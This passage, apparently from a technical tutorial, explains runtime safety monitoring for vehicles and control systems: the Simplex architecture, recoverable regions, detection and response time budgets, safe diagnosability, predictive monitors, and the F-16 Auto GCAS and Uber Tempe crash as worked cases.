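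Braking too late to avoid a collision still reduces the speed of impact. Braking from 39 m reduces it to about the speed of a jogger, and braking from 30 m halves the vehicle's speed. These outcomes all count as the same failure in a proof of "no collision", but a designer should still have the vehicle brake.

### The Simplex architecture

The standard way to switch at the right moment is the Simplex architecture. Lui Sha set it out in a 2001 paper on making complex software more reliable, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. It has three parts: an unverified controller that normally runs the machine, a verified fallback, and a decision module that chooses between them. In each control cycle:

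1. The sensors measure the current state.
2. The unverified controller proposes a command.
3. The decision module works out which state the machine would be in at the next cycle if it carried out that command.
4. If the fallback could still take over from there, and nothing goes wrong on the way, the module passes the command on. Otherwise it hands control to the fallback.

Suppose the vehicle runs this cycle every 0.1 s and the unverified controller proposes to hold 20 m/s. At 43 m from the pallet, the command would bring the vehicle to 41 m, which is inside the recoverable region, so the module allows it. At 41 m, the same command would bring the vehicle to 39 m, which is outside the region, so the module brakes instead and the vehicle stops 1 m short of the pallet.

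The proof is by induction over cycles. The machine starts in the recoverable region. In each cycle, it either carries out a command that leads to another state in the region or follows the fallback, which never leaves the region. The proof doesn't depend on how the unverified controller works, so the controller could be a neural network or a person.

Often the module can't predict exactly one next state, so Phan and colleagues give a version of the test that allows for more than one. Every state the machine could reach during the decision period must be safe, and every state it could be in at the end must be recoverable.

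The module checks whether a command is safe to carry out, not whether it is a good one. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the difference with a sorting program. If a fast but unverified program sorts a list, a simple check can confirm that the result is in order before anyone uses it. There may be no way to tell whether a control command is correct, but it is safe to carry out if the machine would still be within the fallback's limits afterwards. Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight control software was new and complex, while its secondary controller used the control laws of the older 747. He says the aircraft should fly under the new software only within the limits that the old laws can handle.

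A switch that only has to be safe is easy to design, since it can leave the fallback in control all the time. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) repeats this point from earlier work and adds that such a machine may never do its job. The paper compares a good switch to a driving instructor with a second set of brakes, who lets the student drive as long as the instructor can still step in.

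The architecture protects only against faults in the unverified controller. Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues (2017), in *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance*, point out that the guarantee no longer holds if an operating system crash stops the decision module or the fallback. They propose a hardware timer that restarts the whole computer quickly enough for the fallback to meet its deadlines.

### From a linear fallback to an ellipsoid

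The vehicle's recoverable region took two lines of algebra to derive, but for most machines, deriving this region is the hardest part of the design. Sha's solution applies to machines that behave roughly linearly around the state they are supposed to stay in, such as a pendulum that a motor balances upright.

The safety requirement sets limits on the state, such as a maximum tilt and a maximum speed. Foo's lecture slides on *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* explain that the module can't wait until the state reaches one of these limits to switch, because that would be like trying to prevent a collision by braking just before the car hits the wall.

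The designer looks for a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity V that falls while the fallback is in control. A system that starts with V < 1 therefore stays in that region under the fallback. If every state in the region respects the limits, they are all recoverable.

Abdi and colleagues give the general method. The designer approximates the machine's motion by ẋ = Ax + Bu, where x is the list of state variables, measured from the target state, and u is the command. A linear fallback sets u = Kx for a fixed matrix K, so that under the fallback ẋ = (A + BK)x. An optimisation program takes the dynamics and the limits and returns K together with a matrix P such that

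V(x) = xᵀPx

falls along every run, and every state with V(x) < 1 respects the limits. In two dimensions these states fill an ellipse, and in more dimensions an ellipsoid. Foo's slides add that the program looks for the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the limits. Abdi and colleagues report that engineers have used the method for systems as complicated as automated landing manoeuvres for an F-16.

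An example from Hobbs and colleagues is small enough to check by hand. A system has a position x₁ and a velocity x₂, both of which must stay between −1 and 1. The fallback applies the acceleration −x₁ − x₂, which pulls the system back towards zero and damps its motion. The function

V = 1.2x₁² + 0.2x₁x₂ + 1.1x₂²

then changes at the rate −0.2x₁² − 2x₂², which is negative everywhere except at rest at zero. The ellipse V = 1 extends to about 0.92 in position and 0.96 in velocity, so it lies inside the limits.

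The ellipse covers about 69% of the admissible square. Some of the states outside it are beyond recovery. At position 0.95 and velocity 0.95, for example, the fallback can't stop the system from overshooting the limit. But at position 0.95 and velocity 0, the fallback would bring the system back. V is 1.08 there, so a decision module that relies on the ellipse would intervene unnecessarily. Engineers call a region that leaves out recoverable states *conservative*.

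Underestimating the region from which the fallback works reduces performance, but overestimating it would include states from which the fallback fails. Designers therefore accept only approximations that are certain to be too small. That certainty depends on the model of the machine. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha note in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change the dynamics, after which the original design may no longer work.

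### Computing the region in advance or on the spot

Using an ellipsoid computed in advance takes little processing, because the module evaluates a single formula in each cycle. But the ellipsoid has to hold in every condition the machine might meet. Suppose the vehicle brakes at 5 m/s² on a dry road and at 3 m/s² on a wet one. A region that covers both must allow for the wet road's stopping distance, which is 67 m from 20 m/s. The vehicle can't see that far, so it would have to stay below 17.3 m/s even on a dry road.

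Hobbs and colleagues warn that methods for computing the region in advance also become impractical for systems with many state variables, and that the regions they produce may be far smaller than the true ones.

The module can instead test only the current state and leave the region undefined. In each cycle, it simulates what would happen if the fallback took over after the proposed command. For the vehicle, it simulates up to four seconds of braking and checks that the vehicle stops short of the pallet. The module can use the dry-road figure when the road is dry, provided it has that information.

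The simulation has to end somewhere safe, or the module would have to continue it forever. Hobbs and colleagues call the set of acceptable end states a *backup set*. A ground vehicle can stop and stay put, but a fixed-wing aircraft can't, so its designers may use a circle that it can fly indefinitely. A larger backup set allows a shorter simulation, which reduces the effect of small errors in the model because they matter more the further ahead the module predicts. The module also checks the simulation at only a finite number of moments, so it could miss a violation between two of them.

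If the measurements are uncertain, one simulated run isn't enough, so the module has to bound all the states the machine could reach. Musau and colleagues did this on a one-tenth-scale racing car. Their program computes every state the car could reach over a short time if it followed the unverified controller's command. It switches to the safety controller if any of these states touches an obstacle or the predicted path of another car.

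A test of this kind has to predict far enough ahead to leave room for braking. A vehicle that holds 20 m/s covers its 40 m braking distance in 2 s. If the module predicted only 1 s ahead, it would first detect the collision 20 m from the pallet, and the vehicle would still hit the pallet at 14 m/s. The test used by Phan and colleagues predicts only one decision period ahead, but it avoids this problem by requiring the state at the end of that period to be recoverable.

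Bounding the reachable states on the spot is also conservative, because the true set usually has a curved shape and the program has to enclose it in a simpler one, such as a box. The box includes some states that the machine can't reach. Each step of the prediction starts from the whole of the previous box, so the excess grows until the prediction touches obstacles that the machine would have missed.

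*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) compares the options and proposes a combination. Before deployment, the method finds a small core region from which the fallback provably stabilises the robot. It then enlarges the region step by step, adding states from which the robot is sure to reach the part already certified. It repeats this for many narrow ranges of operating conditions. During operation, the decision module puts together the region that fits the current conditions, and it can also choose among several verified fallbacks.

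| Basis for the switch | Computation during operation | Why it may switch too early |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed ellipsoid | one formula | it has to cover all conditions, and it fits nonlinear systems poorly |
| A formula that predicts one control period ahead | one formula | the safety certificate behind the formula may be too cautious |
| All reachable states, computed on the spot | heavy, and may not finish within the cycle | the excess in the enclosing shapes accumulates |
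| Precomputed regions for the current conditions (Jäger and colleagues) | 0.028 ms on average, 4.13 ms at worst | each region is still an approximation |

Jäger and colleagues tested the method on a wheeled robot that follows a path, first in two simulations and then on hardware. It kept the robot safe when they injected faults and when a controller trained to imitate demonstrations was driving. The decision module took up less than 10% of each control period, but a timing argument has to use the worst case, which is almost 150 times the average. A vehicle moving at 20 m/s travels 8 cm in 4.13 ms, a small distance to give up for a larger region. The results come from one slow kind of machine, and the same preparation might not be possible for a system with many more state variables.

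### A switch that waits: Auto GCAS

Fighter pilots have flown with such a switch since 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of an F-16 that is about to fly into the ground. In the terms of the Simplex architecture, the pilot is the unverified controller. Hobbs and colleagues describe the system in detail.

The fallback is a single manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls its wings level and then pulls up at 5 g. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if the manoeuvre started now, and compares it with stored terrain data plus a safety buffer. The manoeuvre begins when the predicted path meets the buffered terrain and ends as soon as the aircraft is certain to clear the ground. In some situations, a different manoeuvre, such as a turn along a valley, could be started later and still work. But a fixed manoeuvre is easier to verify,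 and pilots trusted this one because it matched their training.

The system is designed to wait until nearly the last moment. Its designers ranked their requirements in the order "do no harm", "do not interfere" and "prevent collisions". Preventing collisions comes last because fighter pilots often fly close to the ground deliberately, and a system that kept pulling them away from it would ruin their missions. One pilot told researchers that a single false activation would probably be enough to make pilots turn the system off, and it can't prevent collisions when it is off.

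To find out how long the system should wait before taking over, researchers ran a study in 1995 in which pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles. Each pilot started a recovery when it began to feel necessary. The researchers measured each start in "time available", where zero means that the aircraft would just scrape the ground. They settled on a threshold of 1.5 s. An alert pilot would have acted before then, so a takeover with less time remaining doesn't count as a nuisance. For low flying, pilots can choose a mode with smaller buffers, which gives them less protection.

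The 1.5 s is a limit on how early the system may act. The buffers and accurate terrain data have to keep it from acting too late. The system doesn't activate during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow for the manoeuvre, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed.

The US military released the cockpit video of a recovery over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at almost 9 g, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. At that average rate, it fell more than 1,300 feet every 1.5 s. Auto GCAS took over, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. One recovery can't show how often the system succeeds, and Hobbs and colleagues cite its 98% reliability only as a reason test pilots trust it. But the event does show why the fallback has to be automatic, because the pilot was unconscious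 for both of the warnings that came before the automatic manoeuvre. From 12,500 feet down, his instructor radioed him to recover, and a voice in the cockpit called out "altitude, altitude" just before the aircraft passed 11,000 feet.

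## Fitting detection and response into the time available

The vehicle first detects the pallet at 50 m and must be braking by 40 m, which leaves 0.5 s at 20 m/s. Its brakes take effect 0.6 s after an alarm, so even if the monitor raises the alarm at once, braking starts only at 38 m. The vehicle then hits the pallet at √(20² − 2 × 5 × 38), or about 4.5 m/s.

At 19.5 m/s the vehicle stops in time. It travels 11.7 m in 0.6 s, which leaves 38.3 m, and it needs 38.0 m to stop. In general, if the time from first possible sight to braking is τ seconds, a vehicle at speed v stops for the pallet as long as

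τv + v²/10 ≤ 50

With τ = 0.6 s, the highest speed that satisfies this is 19.56 m/s.

### Which runs the condition has to cover

To turn this arithmetic into a proof, a designer has to say which situations the proof covers. It needs an assumption W that is weaker than the original assumption A ("no stationary object stands in the lane") and still holds when A fails, such as "any object in the lane stands still and is at least 50 m away when it comes into view". The proof can't use A itself, because it concerns what happens once A is false. With no assumption at all, it would have to cover a pallet falling off a lorry 5 m in front of the vehicle.

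Let x be the state of the system, R the recoverable region, T_det the detection delay and T_resp the response latency. The timing condition is then

x(t + T_det + T_resp) ∈ R, for every run that W allows and in which A fails at time t

The system must also meet the safety requirement up to that moment. This needs a separate check if the system can violate the requirement and then recover, as when a tank briefly exceeds its temperature limit.

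The result depends largely on the choice of W. If W also allows objects to drop into the lane 30 m ahead, the vehicle has to slow to about 14.5 m/s. The condition also depends on what the ordinary controller does until the fallback takes effect. The figure of 4.5 m/s assumes that the vehicle holds its speed. If it accelerated at 2 m/s² during the 0.6 s, it would hit the pallet at about 8.5 m/s.

A simpler test is to add the longest detection delay to the longest response latency and compare the sum with the shortest time in which the system could become unrecoverable. A system that passes satisfies the condition, but the test can also reject systems that work. Suppose the vehicle normally takes ten frames a second but takes only two below 5 m/s to save power. Its longest detection delay is then 0.5 s, which would be too long at 19 m/s. But that delay occurs only at low speeds, where the vehicle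 has more than nine seconds to spare.

Some delays have no upper limit, such as those of a statistical test for sensor drift. The designer can then only require that the condition holds with high probability:

P(x(t + T_det + T_resp) ∈ R) ≥ 1 − ε

The probability here is taken over the runs that W allows and in which A fails, so the designer also needs to know how likely the different runs are. A short average delay isn't enough. If detection and response together take 0.3 s in nine cases out of ten and 1 s in the tenth, the average is 0.37 s. That is less than the 0.5 s available at 20 m/s, but the vehicle still brakes too late in the tenth case.

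The time needed and the time available may also depend on each other. Darkness can both slow recognition and shorten the camera's detection range, so a designer who measures the two times separately and treats them as independent will underestimate the risk. ε is a probability per violation, so if the vehicle meets a pallet once every 1,000 hours and brakes too late in 1% of cases, it has a collision about once every 100,000 hours.

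### What uses up the time

The 0.6 s covers only what happens after the alarm. Suppose the vehicle's camera takes ten frames per second, and the monitor waits for two frames in a row that show an object.

| Stage | Longest time | Distance at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the next frame | 0.1 s | 2 m |
| Waiting for another frame to confirm it | 0.1 s | 2 m |
| Processing the image | 0.1 s | 2 m |
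| Sending the alarm to the brake controller | 0.1 s | 2 m |
| Building up brake pressure | 0.5 s | 10 m |

The total is 0.9 s, which lowers the highest safe speed from 19.56 m/s to 18.3 m/s. At these speeds, each further tenth of a second lowers it by about 0.4 m/s.

The table is based on a camera that never misses the pallet. If the camera instead has a one-in-ten chance of missing it in each frame, independently of the other frames, the monitor needs more than two frames in 19% of cases and more than four in about 3%. A filter that waits for confirmation therefore adds more to the longest delays than to the average.

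Delays also make measurements out of date. If a distance reading is 0.1 s old, the vehicle is 2 m closer to the pallet than the reading indicates. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists stale estimates, communication delay and worn actuators among the faults that can turn an acceptable command into an unsafe movement.

When a person has to respond to the alarm, their response usually takes longer than all the other stages together. In the Uber test drive discussed below, the operator took control 3 s after an alert that the automated system was disengaging. If the vehicle started braking another 3 s later because somebody had to press the pedal, its highest safe speed would be about 10 m/s. This is a single reaction to an alert that wasn't about an obstacle, but it suggests why a human fallback needs a much longer warning.

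### Switching early enough

In a Simplex design, the decision module runs at intervals, so it has to switch before the system reaches the edge of the recoverable region. Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, a framework for programming robots, derive a rule for how early to switch. Let Δ be the time between two runs of the decision module. At each run, the module computes every state that the robot could reach within 2Δ, whatever commands it receives. If any of these states lies outside the safe set, the module hands control to the safe controller. The safe controller must always keep the robot inside the safe set once it is there, so this set serves as the recoverable region.

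The module looks two periods ahead because up to 2Δ can pass before the safe controller issues its first command. If the module leaves the ordinary controller in charge, it can't intervene until its next run, Δ later. The safe controller also runs at intervals of up to Δ, so its first command may come another Δ after that. If the robot can't leave the safe set within 2Δ, it will still be inside when that command comes. In the timing condition, Δ is both the longest detection delay and the longest response latency.

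In the example drone program, the decision module runs every 150 ms, so it looks 300 ms ahead. The safe controller runs every 60 ms, so by the same reasoning looking 210 ms ahead (150 + 60) would be enough. Using a fixed factor of two is simpler, but the program then switches to the safe controller a little earlier than necessary.

For the vehicle, suppose Δ is 0.1 s, the brakes work instantly and the ordinary controller can accelerate at up to 2 m/s². The vehicle would travel 4 m in 0.2 s at full acceleration from 20 m/s, and its stopping distance would grow by 1.6 m. The module therefore switches if the pallet is less than about 45.7 m away, although the brakes could still stop the vehicle in time from 40 m.

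The proof of the rule assumes that the safe controller can keep the robot in the safe set from its first command onwards. If the brakes respond slowly, the designer has to build that lag into the safe set or look further ahead. The vehicle would have to look 0.7 s ahead, to cover the 0.1 s until the next check and the 0.6 s until the brakes take effect. Even at a steady 20 m/s, it travels 14 m in that time, but it has only 10 m.

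Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, describe another common technique, which shrinks the recoverable region by the fastest possible rate of change times the length of a time step. They use a function h that is positive inside the region and zero at its edge. If h can fall at a rate of at most r and the module runs every η seconds, the module switches when

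h < rη

For the vehicle, h is the margin d − v²/10 from the previous section. When the vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s and accelerating fully, h falls at 28 m/s, so with η = 0.1 s the module switches when h drops below 2.8 m.

This is quicker to compute than a full set of reachable states, but r has to be the fastest rate at any point during the step, and Mehmood and colleagues compute it for the current state. The vehicle speeds up during the step, so its margin falls by 2.81 m, about 1 cm more than their calculation gives. That difference hardly matters for a vehicle, but it grows with the length of the step, and a strict proof has to account for it.

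Both designs also have a rule for returning control to the ordinary controller. Mehmood and colleagues require a margin of several steps instead of one, so that the module doesn't switch back and forth. Desai and colleagues return control only once the robot is in a smaller set, from which no command can take it out of the safe set within 2Δ. They point out that a long Δ makes the robot's behavior more conservative, because the safe controller runs more often. A short Δ lets the ordinary controller run for longer but may cause more switching.

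### The fault tolerant time interval

Car engineers already work with a version of the timing condition. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, uses a *fault tolerant time interval*. Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues (2024), in *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*, give its definition as the minimum time from a fault in such a system to a possible hazardous event. The safety mechanisms have to detect the fault and react to it within this interval:

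fault detection time + fault reaction time < fault tolerant time interval

A safety manual from the chip maker Texas Instruments (2024) applies this to a microcontroller. The chip has to reach a safe state within the interval, which limits how long it can go between self-tests. If the interval is 100 ms and the reaction takes 20 ms, a self-test every 100 ms is not frequent enough, because a fault just after one test could go undetected until the next. The time between tests plus the time each test takes has to be less than 80 ms.

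The standard also calls for engineers to divide the interval among the parts of the system, but *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) says it gives very little guidance on how.

The standard's interval ends at the hazardous event, whereas the timing condition ends at the last moment when the fallback still works. The two moments are the same if cutting the power to a motor removes the danger at once, but they are far apart for the vehicle. Without braking, the vehicle reaches the pallet 2.5 s after the pallet first comes into view. Braking prevents the collision only if it starts within the first 0.5 s, so a delay of 0.6 s is too long. (A pallet isn't an electronic fault, so the standard's interval doesn't strictly apply to it, but the arithmetic is the same.)

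Counting all the braking time as reaction time is the opposite mistake. At 19 m/s, the vehicle would reach the pallet in 2.6 s without braking, while the delay and braking together take 4.4 s. Comparing these times would lead the designer to reject this speed, although the vehicle would stop 2.5 m before the pallet. If a fallback works gradually, the designer has to work out when it stops being effective.

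### Detecting a fault before the forbidden event

Some systems are easier to describe by the order of their events than by time and distance. Andrea Paoli and Stéphane Lafortune introduced a version of the condition for these systems in *Safe diagnosability for fault-tolerant supervision of discrete-event systems* (2005). *Safe diagnosability* requires the observer to become certain of a fault within a fixed number of steps and before any forbidden sequence of events occurs.

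In an example plant, a pump sends water through a valve. In each cycle, the controller signals the valve to open and then starts the pump. The hidden fault is a valve that has stuck shut since the last cycle, and the forbidden event is a burst pipe. The table compares three versions of this plant with different sensors.

| Sensor | Events after the valve has stuck | Diagnosable | Safe diagnosable | Safe controllable |
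|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow pressure sensor | open command, pump starts, pipe bursts, "pressure lost" | yes | no | no |
| Fast pressure sensor | open command, pump starts, "pressure high", pipe bursts | yes | yes | no |
| Valve position sensor | open command, "valve shut", pump starts, pipe bursts | yes | yes | yes |

In all three versions, the observer can be certain of the fault within four events. With the slow pressure sensor, the pipe has already burst by then. The fast sensor detects the fault before the pipe bursts, but nothing in this plant can prevent the burst once the pump is running.

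*A fault tolerant architecture for supervisory control of discrete event systems* (Paoli, Sartini and Lafortune, 2008) therefore adds the property in the last column. A system is *safe controllable* if it is safe diagnosable, which limits the detection delay, and the controller can always prevent some event between the detection and the forbidden sequence. With the valve position sensor, this event is the start of the pump.

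An algorithm can test for safe diagnosability by tracking all the states the system could be in after each observation. It marks every state that the system can reach only through a forbidden sequence. The test fails if the system could be in a marked state while the observer is still uncertain about the fault, or when the observer first becomes certain.

These properties concern the order of events, not how long they take. If the plant with the fast pressure sensor had an emergency stop for the pump, it would count as safe controllable even if the pipe burst 0.1 s after "pressure high" and the pump took a second to stop. A designer still has to check the actual timing in such a case.

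*Decentralized Diagnosis of Event-Driven Systems for Safely Reacting to Failures* extends the property to several monitors, requiring at least one to detect the fault before the system breaks its safety specification. This is equivalent to requiring that at least one monitor detects each fault within a bounded delay, and with no delay once the next event could break the specification. Liu and Qiu (2008), in *Safe Diagnosability of Stochastic Discrete Event Systems*, define a version of the property for systems whose events have probabilities.

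### The Tempe collision as a time budget

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo SUV, was driving itself at just under 45 mph, or about 20 m/s. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report contains a detailed timeline from the car's data.

| Time before impact | How the software classified her | Path it predicted for her |
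|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 s | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 s | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 s | vehicle | along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | vehicle and unknown object by turns | stationary or along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 s | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's path |
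| 1.2 s | bicycle | in the car's path |

The sensors had detected the pedestrian early enough. But each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, which would have shown that she was walking across the road. It then treated her as stationary or assumed that she would follow the lane, as a vehicle or a cyclist usually does.

The software also assigned no expected destination to pedestrians who weren't at a crosswalk. It could still have predicted that she would cross, but only after classifying her as a pedestrian for some time, which it never did. The design thus relied on people crossing at crosswalks, although operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered pedestrians who didn't.

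Uber's software planned to steer around the pedestrian 1.5 s before impact, but 0.3 s later it no longer could. It then detected an emergency, but it was designed to suppress braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber's engineers added this delay because they worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* gives the same length and reason for the delay.

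When the second was over, 0.2 s remained before impact. The software was designed to brake hard only if braking within its limits could prevent the collision. Because it couldn't, the software sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually. The car hit her at 39 mph.

The recorded speeds give a rough estimate of the time available. The software limited braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s² per second, so full braking took 1.4 s to build up. Under these limits, the car needed about 42 m to stop, and it was that far from the point of impact a little over two seconds before the collision. The software therefore had roughly 3.4 s after the first detection to recognise the danger, but it took 4.4 s.

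The car could brake at about 9 m/s², harder than its software allowed. When the software detected the emergency, the car was about 22 m away and needed almost 21 m to stop at that rate. That left less than a tenth of a second for the brakes to respond, and the suppression lasted one second. Removing the suppression alone would probably have made little difference, though, because the software would still have prevented hard braking.

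That left the operator as the fallback. She was looking down from about 6 s to 1 s before impact, while her phone was streaming a television show. The software gave no alert when the suppression began, so its only warning came 0.2 s before impact. She started to steer 0.02 s before the collision and braked 0.7 s after it.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, but Uber's software switched it off during automated driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors, and found that its system would have started braking 1.4 s before impact. It would have avoided the collision in 17 of them, because slowing the car gave her time to walk clear, and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Considering only stopping distance can therefore underestimate the time available to avoid a moving pedestrian.

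Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In the company's simulation of the crash, the new version classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 s before the original impact and braked in time. The engineers already knew the details of the crash, so the simulation shows that there was enough time to respond, but not how reliably the software would respond in time in other situations.

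### Measuring the budget

Designers can measure the delays by deliberately causing violations and timing how long the fallback takes to start working. The violations have to come at random moments, because if a test rig always places the pallet in view just before the camera takes a frame, the measurements leave out the wait for the next frame. Tests in which the monitor never raises an alarm have to count as late. Leaving them out would make a monitor that misses the hardest cases look fast.

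Engineers also have to measure the time available. Jones and colleagues note that engineers usually record exactly when a fault occurs but judge subjectively when the hazardous event begins. Jones and colleagues instead calculate a hazard score from 0 to 100, based on factors such as distance, relative speed and visibility. They measure the interval from the fault until the score passes a chosen threshold, and the shortest interval measured for a hazard becomes its fault tolerant time interval. For a fallback such as braking, that threshold would have to mark the edge of the recoverable region. The shortest interval in the tests may also be longer than the shortest one on the road.

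The most useful results are the share of tests in which the fallback took effect too late and the longest delays. If none of 3,000 independent tests is late, the designer can be 95% confident that fewer than about one violation in 1,000 leads to a late response under the same conditions. Establishing the worst-case delay requires analyzing how the hardware and software schedule their work, because no number of tests can rule out a longer delay.

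A designer who can only measure each stage separately can plan for rare long delays by adding up a limit for each stage. The sum of the average delays does not account for them. If each of five stages exceeds its limit in at most 1% of cases, the total exceeds the sum of the limits in at most 5% of cases, even if the delays depend on each other.

When the total is too long, removing a confirmation step saves time but can cause many more false alarms. If one frame in 10,000 falsely shows an object, a monitor that reacts to a single frame raises a false alarm about every 17 minutes. If it waits for a second frame and the errors are independent, it raises one about every 2,800 hours. Removing the second frame would then save only 0.1 s, which isn't worth the extra false alarms. But a shadow that looks like a pallet in one frame may still look like one in the next. If half of the false readings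 recur in the next frame, waiting for it only reduces false alarms to about one every half hour.

After the crash, Uber shortened its one-second suppression in stages, testing the effect as it went, and then removed it. The company reported no increase in false alarms. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph at the time of the crash. A car needs less than a third as much braking distance at 25 mph than at 45 mph, so its software can wait much longer before it has to treat an object as an emergency.

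## Raising the alarm before the violation occurs

When detection and response together take too long, a designer can try to raise the alarm earlier. The monitors described so far raise an alarm only after there is evidence of a violation. A *predictive monitor* also has a model of what can happen next, so it can raise an alarm while the assumption still holds, but the alarm is only as reliable as the model.

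### Ruling out continuations with a model

The three-valued verdict depends on every continuation of the trace, including some that the machine can't produce. Suppose the vehicle's proof also assumes that the camera never goes dark, written G (not dark). If the camera's power supply fails, a backup battery keeps it running for exactly two more seconds. The power unit reports "supply lost" at once, "reserve low" a second later and "dark" when the image disappears. A monitor without a model of this sequence has to allow for the power coming back, so it can't report a violation until "dark". With such a model, it can report the violation at "supply lost", two events earlier.

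| Trace so far | Verdict without the model | Verdict with the model |
|---|---|---|
| normal | not yet known | not yet known |
| normal, supply lost | not yet known | violated |
| normal, supply lost, reserve low | not yet known | violated |
| normal, supply lost, reserve low, dark | violated | violated |

Computer scientists call this way of assigning verdicts *predictive semantics*. Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta (2019), in *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification with Partial Observability and Resets*, define a version with four verdicts. Let K be the set of infinite runs that the model allows. For an assumption φ and a trace t, the verdict is

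- "out of model" if no run in K begins with t,
- "satisfied" if such runs exist and all of them satisfy φ,
- "violated" if such runs exist and all of them violate φ,
- "not yet known" otherwise.

If the sensors record only some events, the monitor considers every run in K that matches what they recorded.

A model can also make it possible to refute an assumption that no trace alone can refute, such as "the remote operator eventually replies". If the model rules out replies from an operator who has logged off for good, the log-off refutes the assumption.

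*Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (Cimatti, Grosen and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to deadlines. One example property requires an event *a* within the first 10 time units and no event *b* within the first 20. Without a model, a monitor can't report "satisfied" until time 20 has passed, because *b* could still occur. A model might rule out any *b* within 10 time units after an *a*. Then, if *a* occurs at times 3 and 12 and *b* has not occurred, the monitor can report "satisfied" at time 12, since the model excludes *b* until time 22. If *b* occurs at time 21 anyway, the property still holds, but the model was wrong.

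### When the model contains the assumption

If the monitor reuses the model from the safety proof, it reports "satisfied" from the start, because every run in K satisfies the assumption. It switches to "out of model" only when the observations contradict the model. If K contains exactly the runs that satisfy the assumption, this happens at the minimal bad prefix, so using the model does not make the alarm any earlier.

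The main objection to using prediction here is that the prediction rests on a model, and the event to be predicted is that model's failure. In an example from Cimatti and colleagues, a monitor checks that p never occurs, using a model in which p occurs at most once. After the first p, somebody fixes the problem and resets the monitor so that it checks the property from that point on. The monitor now reports "satisfied", because the model rules out a second p. If a second p does occur, the verdict changes to "out of model" only at that moment.

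To predict that an assumption will fail, the monitor needs a wider model that allows the failure, like the weaker assumption W in the timing condition. The camera monitor's model includes power failures but not a stone hitting the lens, so the monitor can't predict the stone. Adding more kinds of failure adds continuations, which can delay the verdict. For example, if the model allowed the power to come back after "reserve low", the monitor would again have to wait for "dark".

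### Events that an observer can always predict

A designer can work out from the model whether there will always be some warning before an event. Genc and Lafortune's *Predictability of event occurrences in partially-observed discrete-event systems* (2009) defines an event as *predictable* if the observer always becomes certain, before the event occurs, that it will. *Predictability of Sequence Patterns in Discrete Event Systems*, by Jéron, Marchand and colleagues, extends the idea to patterns of events, such as three failed restarts in a row.

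The original definition doesn't say how long before the event the observer becomes certain. Cassez and Grastien (2013), in *Predictability of Event Occurrences in Timed Systems*, therefore add a minimum lead time. In their example, an observer sees the events a, b and c and wants to predict f. There are two kinds of run:

- A hidden event is followed by a and then by b again and again, and f never occurs.
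- a occurs at time 1, c at time 3, and f between times 5 and 6.

An observer who knows only the order of events has to wait for c, because both kinds of run show an a. With a clock, the observer can be certain by time 2, because a harmless run would have shown a b by then. Since f can't occur before time 5, the observer has at least 3 time units of warning.

The test for whether a given lead time is possible is similar to the test for diagnosability. A lead time of k is impossible if two runs of the system look the same until k time units before the event occurs in one of them, and the other can continue forever without the event. Cassez and Grastien also show how to compute the longest lead time that a finite-state model allows.

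By this test, the vehicle can't predict a pallet that is still out of sight, because the trace is the same as on an empty road until the pallet comes into view.

### How far ahead to look

A predictive monitor looks ahead over a fixed period, called its *horizon*. To leave enough time for the fallback, the horizon has to satisfy

horizon ≥ response latency + time the fallback needs to reach safety

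The time between predictions and the time each one takes to compute come on top of this.

Suppose the designer wants the vehicle to stop before the camera goes dark. At 20 m/s, the brakes take effect after 0.6 s and need another 4 s to stop the vehicle, so the alarm has to come 4.6 s in advance. The backup battery gives only 2 s, so the vehicle would still be moving at 13 m/s when the image disappeared. A battery that lasted 5 s would solve the problem without changing the monitor.

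A collision warning can use a shorter horizon if it predicts what happens when the vehicle holds its speed. At 20 m/s, the vehicle has to start braking 2 s before the predicted impact, and the response latency raises the minimum horizon to 2.6 s. (A monitor that simulates the braking has to follow it to a standstill, which again takes 4.6 s.) The vehicle covers 52 m in 2.6 s but can see only 50 m, so a longer horizon doesn't help with the pallet unless something else reveals it earlier.

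Looking further ahead than necessary causes false alarms. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm whenever a pedestrian could reach the lane within the horizon, and pedestrians can walk at 2 m/s. With a horizon of 2.6 s, anyone within about 5 m of the lane triggers the alarm. With a horizon of 10 s, anyone within 20 m triggers it, which on many streets includes everybody on the pavement.

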